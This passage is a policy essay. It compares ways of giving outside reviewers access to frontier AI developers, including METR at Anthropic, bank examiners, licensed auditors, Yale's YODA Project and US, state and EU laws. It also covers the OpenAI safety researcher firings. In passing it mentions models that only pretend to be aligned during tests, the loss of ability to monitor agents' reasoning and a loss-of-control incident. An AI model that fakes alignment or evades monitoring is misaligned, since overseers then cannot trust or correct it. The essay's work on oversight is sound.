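If a developer breaks its promises about redactions or deadlines, a reviewer with voluntary access has only the contract to rely on. The developer usually chose the reviewer and decides whether to invite them back. Most of the other ways to divide these powers have been in use for years, though often outside AI.

| Design | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | What the reviewer can compel | Who sees the result | Best example |
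|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer chosen by the developer | The developer | The developer, or the reviewer's donors | Nothing | The public, after redactions | METR at Anthropic |
| Accredited private auditor | The developer, from an approved list | The developer | Whatever the law on audits covers | The developer's board and a regulator; the public sees part | Auditors of listed companies |
| Trusted intermediary | The intermediary | The company that owns the data | Whatever the contract covers | Approved researchers, who then publish | Yale's YODA Project |
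| Confidential filing | The government, whose officials read the files | Taxpayers | Whatever the law lists | Officials; the public gets a summary | The European AI Office |
| Public institute | The institute, which uses its own experts | Taxpayers | Nothing, unless a law gives it powers | The government; the public sees part | The UK's AI Security Institute |

### Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners

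Anthropic wants an outside evaluator to have expertise, financial and operational independence, enough access, and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The expertise includes noticing when a test has failed because the AI model was only pretending to be aligned. These are good conditions, but Anthropic also decides who meets them. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that experts have raised this concern about both Anthropic and OpenAI.

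Anthropic compares METR's six embedded reviewers to resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does. The company admits that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

The biggest difference between a US bank examiner and METR is legal power. The examiner can inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. If the bank ignores the findings, the examiner's agency can order it to stop a practice, fine it or remove its managers. If Anthropic refuses a request from METR, the most METR can do is tell the public.

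Bank examiners can also read a bank's legal advice, because federal law lets the bank show its supervisor privileged documents without losing the privilege. AI developers have no such protection, which gives Anthropic a reason to withhold privileged documents from METR. Congress could extend the protection to AI developers with a short provision, though it would probably cover only disclosures to government-licensed reviewers.

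Bank examiners' teams are also much larger. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of JPMorgan Chase's regulators, had about 65 examiners at the bank in 2012, when JPMorgan's London office lost about $6 billion on trades. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs used this comparison to criticize Anthropic's scheme in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, arguing that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and would judge the scheme by whether the team grows as the AI models become more capable.

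But the 65 examiners, despite their legal powers, didn't prevent JPMorgan's loss. A Senate investigation found that the trading unit had stopped sending some of its regular reports and that the regulator had not asked about the missing ones. Even a small team can find problems, as one METR employee did in three weeks of examining Anthropic's monitoring, but six people can't support a claim that the company has no serious problem anywhere.

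METR can publish its findings with narrow redactions, whereas bank examiners' reports are confidential and even the bank may not publish them. Legislators who have no AI regulator to ask can at least read what METR publishes. But Clubic reported that METR's embedded staff keep their unpublished work from colleagues on other Anthropic projects, so METR's other reports on the company can't draw on it.

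### Licensed auditors

Financial auditing shows how a law can make reviewers more independent even when the companies they review still pick and pay them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also put a committee of each company's independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor and set up a public board to inspect auditors.

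California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. From 2029, anyone in the state who audits the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law must first register. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes the independence rules. Auditors may not have a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the matter at the developer in the past 12 months. The state can also designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", a higher status.

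No developer has to hire either kind of auditor, although an audit may reduce its liability if its AI causes harm. The laws also base the audit on controls that state law already requires. An auditor would have a right to examine a capability forecast only if another law required developers to produce one.

Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, wants a competitive market of licensed verifiers. Its co-founder, Andrew Freedman, argues that the technology changes so fast that fixed rules will go out of date, while competing verifiers will keep improving their methods. That is plausible for testing methods, but developers would be the verifiers' customers, and some would look for the most lenient one. The licensing body would have to recheck a sample of each verifier's work or assign verifiers to developers itself. Florida's hurricane commission avoids this problem by sending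 its own team.

### Johnson & Johnson and Yale

Drug companies faced a similar complaint about choosing who could see their data, and one of them gave the choice away.

The arrangement grew out of a dispute over Infuse, a product that makes bone grow after spinal surgery. In 2011 critics said the published trials, sponsored by its maker, Medtronic, had understated the harms. Medtronic gave the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project its trial data and $2.5 million, and Yale commissioned two teams to analyse the same data separately. Both reported in 2013. One found that Infuse helped bones fuse but reduced pain by too little to matter to patients, and the other found no proven advantage over an ordinary bone graft. Readers had more reason to trust the main finding because two teams had reached it, and they could see where one team's judgement had affected the wording.

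In 2014 Johnson & Johnson gave the same project the final decision on who could use data from its drug trials. It works like this:

1. A researcher submits a question and a plan of analysis, which the project makes public.
2. The company checks whether it has the data and whether sharing them would endanger patients' privacy.
3. Yale decides.
4. The researcher signs an agreement, analyses anonymised data on a secure system, and undertakes to make the results public.

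Johnson & Johnson pays for the work but can't reject a researcher for asking a question it dislikes. The company still has some influence, because it chose Yale and a contract can end.

An AI developer could deposit its forecasts, their earlier versions and its assumption register with a university on similar terms. The developer could warn the university about a hazardous detail or an applicant who works for a rival, but the university would decide whether to grant access. Outsiders could then no longer complain that the developer had picked a friendly reviewer.

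AI material would be harder to handle, though. A rival gains little from the records of a finished drug trial but could gain a lot from a current forecast, so the university would have to admit far fewer people. It would also need to know what to ask for. Anyone can use the public registers of drug trials to find one that is missing from the archive, but nobody outside an AI developer has a list of its forecasts. The contract should therefore require an index of every forecast and risk assessment that managers have used for a major decision, including those the developer doesn't want to deposit.

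### Governments as readers and testers

When developers file material confidentially with a government, officials can compare companies without any of them seeing a rival's plans. Filing also costs the developer less than hosting a review. The arrangement depends on officials who can tell a good forecast from a bad one, and such people are scarce and expensive to hire.

Governments can get technical expertise by setting up a public institute. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and tests AI models before release, but no law gives it a right of access, so it relies on agreements with developers. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's governor has launched a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, that will test advanced AI systems and help the state review developers' safety frameworks.

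Pairing New York's state office with the centre looks promising because the office has legal powers and the centre should have the expertise. But if the centre receives only published frameworks, it will have no more information than the public has.

### The law in December 2026

The newest commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September. They agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the target dates that the White House announced on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the team, hire the auditor and announce a process for controls that monitor alignment. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum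 internal standards for the controls, and each will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

President Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported. It also specifies no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The auditor is to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection work. That would cover the 90% figure for safeguards in the earlier risk model, but not the number of attackers or the developer's forecast of what its next AI model will be able to do.

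California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new AI model, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law's text, as posted on CounselStack, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, developers must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of the risk from using their AI models internally. They may redact trade secrets and hazardous details from published documents but must keep the unredacted versions for five years. Officials therefore learn that a developer judged a catastrophic risk to be low, but don't automatically receive the calculation.

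New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. Under current guidance, developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will send the state summaries of their internal-use risk assessments every quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. An Illinois law that takes effect the same day also requires independent audits of compliance.

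The European Union asks for much more. Developers that signed its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, their full safety framework and a report on each AI model that poses systemic risk. The report covers the results of their risk modelling and their assumptions about how people will use the AI model. In the framework, they also estimate when they will have an AI model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of theirs has reached so far. They can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must justify it, including its assumptions and uncertainties.

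That is a capability forecast, or at least the final result of one, and it already goes to a public authority. But each developer largely defines its own tiers and could satisfy the wording with a very wide range of dates. The Code also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the word, as Charnock and colleagues pointed out. Meta refused to sign the Code. Still, officials could use these filings to compare developers' dates and request the curve behind the most surprising one. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the underlying law with fines.

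In the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act would go furthest on risk models. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), it would require very large developers to hire a licensed verification organisation, with access to unredacted material, to continually assess their frameworks, governance, risk monitoring and mitigations. Developers would also have to report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A verifier judging risk monitoring could reasonably ask for a forecast, but the developer could argue that the duty covers only the risks of AI models it has already built. The bill's sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, the latest step listed on LegiScan.

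| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach forecasts? | Does it reach risk models and their assumptions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with the first deadlines weeks away | No | Only assumptions about controls, seen by the auditor |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | No | Summaries |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | Signed, with no duty to have an audit | No | Only where state law already requires the control |
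| RAISE Act (New York) | In force from 1 January 2027 | No | Summaries |
| EU Code of Practice | In force for developers that signed | Yes, estimated dates with assumptions | Yes, in reports to the AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | Possibly, through the verifier | Yes, through the verifier |

In an order of 18 September, Newsom told officials to convene experts, who would have two months to recommend further changes to state law. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists the options, which include placing a verification organisation on site at each leading developer and having such an organisation verify the risk assessments that developers file. The second option would fix the main weakness of SB 53, which is that nobody independent compares a developer's summary with the full assessment.

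### Reporting forecasts to governments

Researchers proposed such reporting well before these laws. In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, proposed that developers of the largest AI models share information with the UK government, including the abilities they predicted their models would have. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), by Noam Kolt and colleagues, proposed that developers report safety-critical information to governments, other developers and independent experts, with each group getting only what it needed. For example, a government might get full details of a predicted ability in biology, while rival developers got a general warning.

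The United States briefly imposed a duty of this kind. Under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, developers had to tell the Department of Commerce about plans to train AI models using more than a set amount of computing power, and about the results of their safety tests. Officials would have learned that a large training run was coming, but not necessarily what the developer expected it to produce. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

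A newer idea is to pass a law now whose strictest duties begin only when forecast risk reaches a set level. Legislators who doubt that the danger is near would lose little by voting for it, since those duties would not take effect if the doubters were right. Legislators who think it is near would avoid passing a law in a hurry later.

Deciding whose forecast counts is difficult. Suppose the duties begin once a dangerous ability is 12 months away. A developer whose staff expect it in 11 months would have a strong reason to report 13. Even an honest forecast may not settle whether the duties apply. An ability two years away at Anthropic's old rate of progress would arrive in about 12.6 months at METR's estimate of 1.9 times that rate. It would take 16 months at the low end of METR's interval, 1.5 times, and less than nine at the high end, 2.8 times. The central estimate is just over the 12-month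 threshold, but there is a considerable chance that the ability will arrive within the year.

The law could instead set the trigger at a probability, such as a 20% chance within 12 months, as estimated by a panel of forecasters who can see every developer's data. The sealed forecasts described earlier would help the panel check whether a developer's official estimate matched the one its managers used. The panel would need access to forecasts to tell whether the trigger had been reached, so the duty to file them would have to start before then.

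### Money and independence

METR accepts no payment from AI companies or their executives. Its money comes from individuals, philanthropies and public bodies such as the UK's institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on developers for access, and it used Anthropic's AI models for free during its study. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. His objection is a reason to want a second reviewer with different connections, but it isn't evidence that METR softened a finding, and METR's three reviews of Anthropic contain plenty of criticism.

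Anthropic's other large partner, the consulting company Accenture, has a more direct conflict of interest. Anthropic will pay Accenture for embedded evaluation, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic has also announced that Accenture has a business group that helps clients adopt Claude. If Accenture's evaluators found that Claude was unsafe, the finding would damage a product their own company sells.

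The researchers' open letter on independent evaluators came out on the day Anthropic announced the partnership. The signatories said evaluators should have no other commercial business with the developer and should accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the first condition. But it is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, while a small firm that depends on one developer's fees might not survive such a loss. It can also supply far more people than METR. Its evaluators could do useful testing under these terms, but Anthropic shouldn't present the result as an independent audit.

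Anthropic said that in the long term the money for outside reviews should come from pooled or government sources. The simplest version is a levy, with an official body collecting the money and choosing the reviewers. If every developer above New York's revenue threshold paid 0.1% of its revenue, each would contribute at least $500,000, roughly the price of a basic audit at the first assurance level.

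Even a levy can weaken oversight if the company can choose to pay a different reviewer instead. The US savings bank Washington Mutual provided 12 to 15% of the revenue of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, and could have switched regulators by changing its charter. The regulator's examiners recorded hundreds of serious problems at the bank but rarely forced it to fix them, and the bank failed in 2008. Developers should therefore owe the levy regardless of which reviewer they get.

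More money would also ease the shortage of reviewers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations. A few small nonprofits can't review every developer's forecasts several times a year, and a developer can cite a delay in finding a reviewer as a reason to go ahead without one.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

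Reviewers also depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak described himself as OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

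Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced. He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any intellectual property. All three researchers warned OpenAI's safety leadership in a letter that the firings were making former colleagues afraid to speak.

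OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns and remained committed to outside assessors, according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). OpenAI gave no details of the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. Most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, but those outsiders hadn't seen the evidence.

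Both accounts could be partly true. If a researcher's job is to brief outsiders and nobody has written down what he may tell them, a message can be part of his job and still break a policy. Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November. It would be hard for outsiders to tell whether the firings had discouraged the remaining employees from talking to them, because they wouldn't know which conversations had been avoided.

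The law gives such employees limited protection. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of that law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to outside reviewers such as METR, so an engineer who reports a broken monitor may be protected when telling the attorney general but not when telling the reviewer responsible for finding such faults. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, has a section against retaliation, but Congress hasn't enacted it.

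Developers could do some of this by contract. In a written agreement with a reviewer, a developer could specify what staff may share and promise not to discipline anyone for a truthful answer within those limits. If the developer still wanted to fire someone over contact with a reviewer, the independent board committee that the Accord calls for could examine the evidence first.

### Whether voluntary access helps or delays the law

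Supporters of voluntary access argue that legislators can't write good rules for material they have never seen. The Hugging Face case supports this argument. Weeks after the outside investigators reported, Newsom, in his order, asked experts to consider adding loss-of-control incidents like that one to the legal definition of a critical safety incident. Legislators could take equally specific ideas from METR's reviews, such as requiring developers to hand over the blank questionnaire behind any staff survey they rely on.

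Critics think voluntary schemes let politicians put off binding ones. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for government scrutiny of the most capable AI models before release. By October the White House had apparently moved towards corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Accord's signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, but set no date for deciding. Joseph Miller, who runs the campaign group PauseAI UK, told CBS News that developers probably won't take strong enough measures unless the government steps in.

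The evidence that the Accord has delayed legislation is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both California audit laws, according to KultureGeek's *Californie : deux nouvelles lois sur l'IA renforcent les audits*. OpenAI has also backed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits, though not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A company that only wanted to stall would be unlikely to do either. Nobody can show that Congress would have acted by now without the Accord.

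The evidence that companies shape the rules is stronger. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state standards commission and had the state develop minimum standards. Amendments on 24 August removed both and made clear that no developer has to have an audit. BSA, the software industry's trade association, welcomed the changes in a letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the law. This doesn't prove that the industry caused the changes. At the federal level, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that large developers discussed oversight of the most capable AI models with White House officials in August, and that smaller companies objected that the rulebook was private.

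Companies can also propose laws that would be weaker than they sound. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework includes severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the blueprint's obligations, though presented as a list, form a sequence with unstated prerequisites. For instance, requiring an audit achieves little until someone has decided what the auditor must check.

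Voluntary access therefore seems more likely to weaken a law's content than to prevent it from passing. Legislators can guard against this by asking reviewers directly what they needed and didn't get, since a developer is unlikely to suggest those items itself. The reviews so far point to several duties that a law could add:

- File the current capability forecast and the assumption register with a public body every quarter, in the form that managers use.
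- Let that body choose the reviewer, and pay for the review from a levy.
- Let licensed reviewers read privileged documents without the developer losing privilege in court.
- Protect staff who answer a licensed reviewer's questions truthfully.
- Penalise false or misleading answers to a reviewer, including answers that leave out a known contrary test.

The last duty would have mattered at Boeing, where no rule required the company to report the 10-second test. All five duties could apply first to the few largest developers, which already write most of this material for their own use.

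The companies' minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, and the federal task force's report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due around 1 February. If the task force has seen only the companies' standards by then, it will probably treat them as the starting point for any rules.
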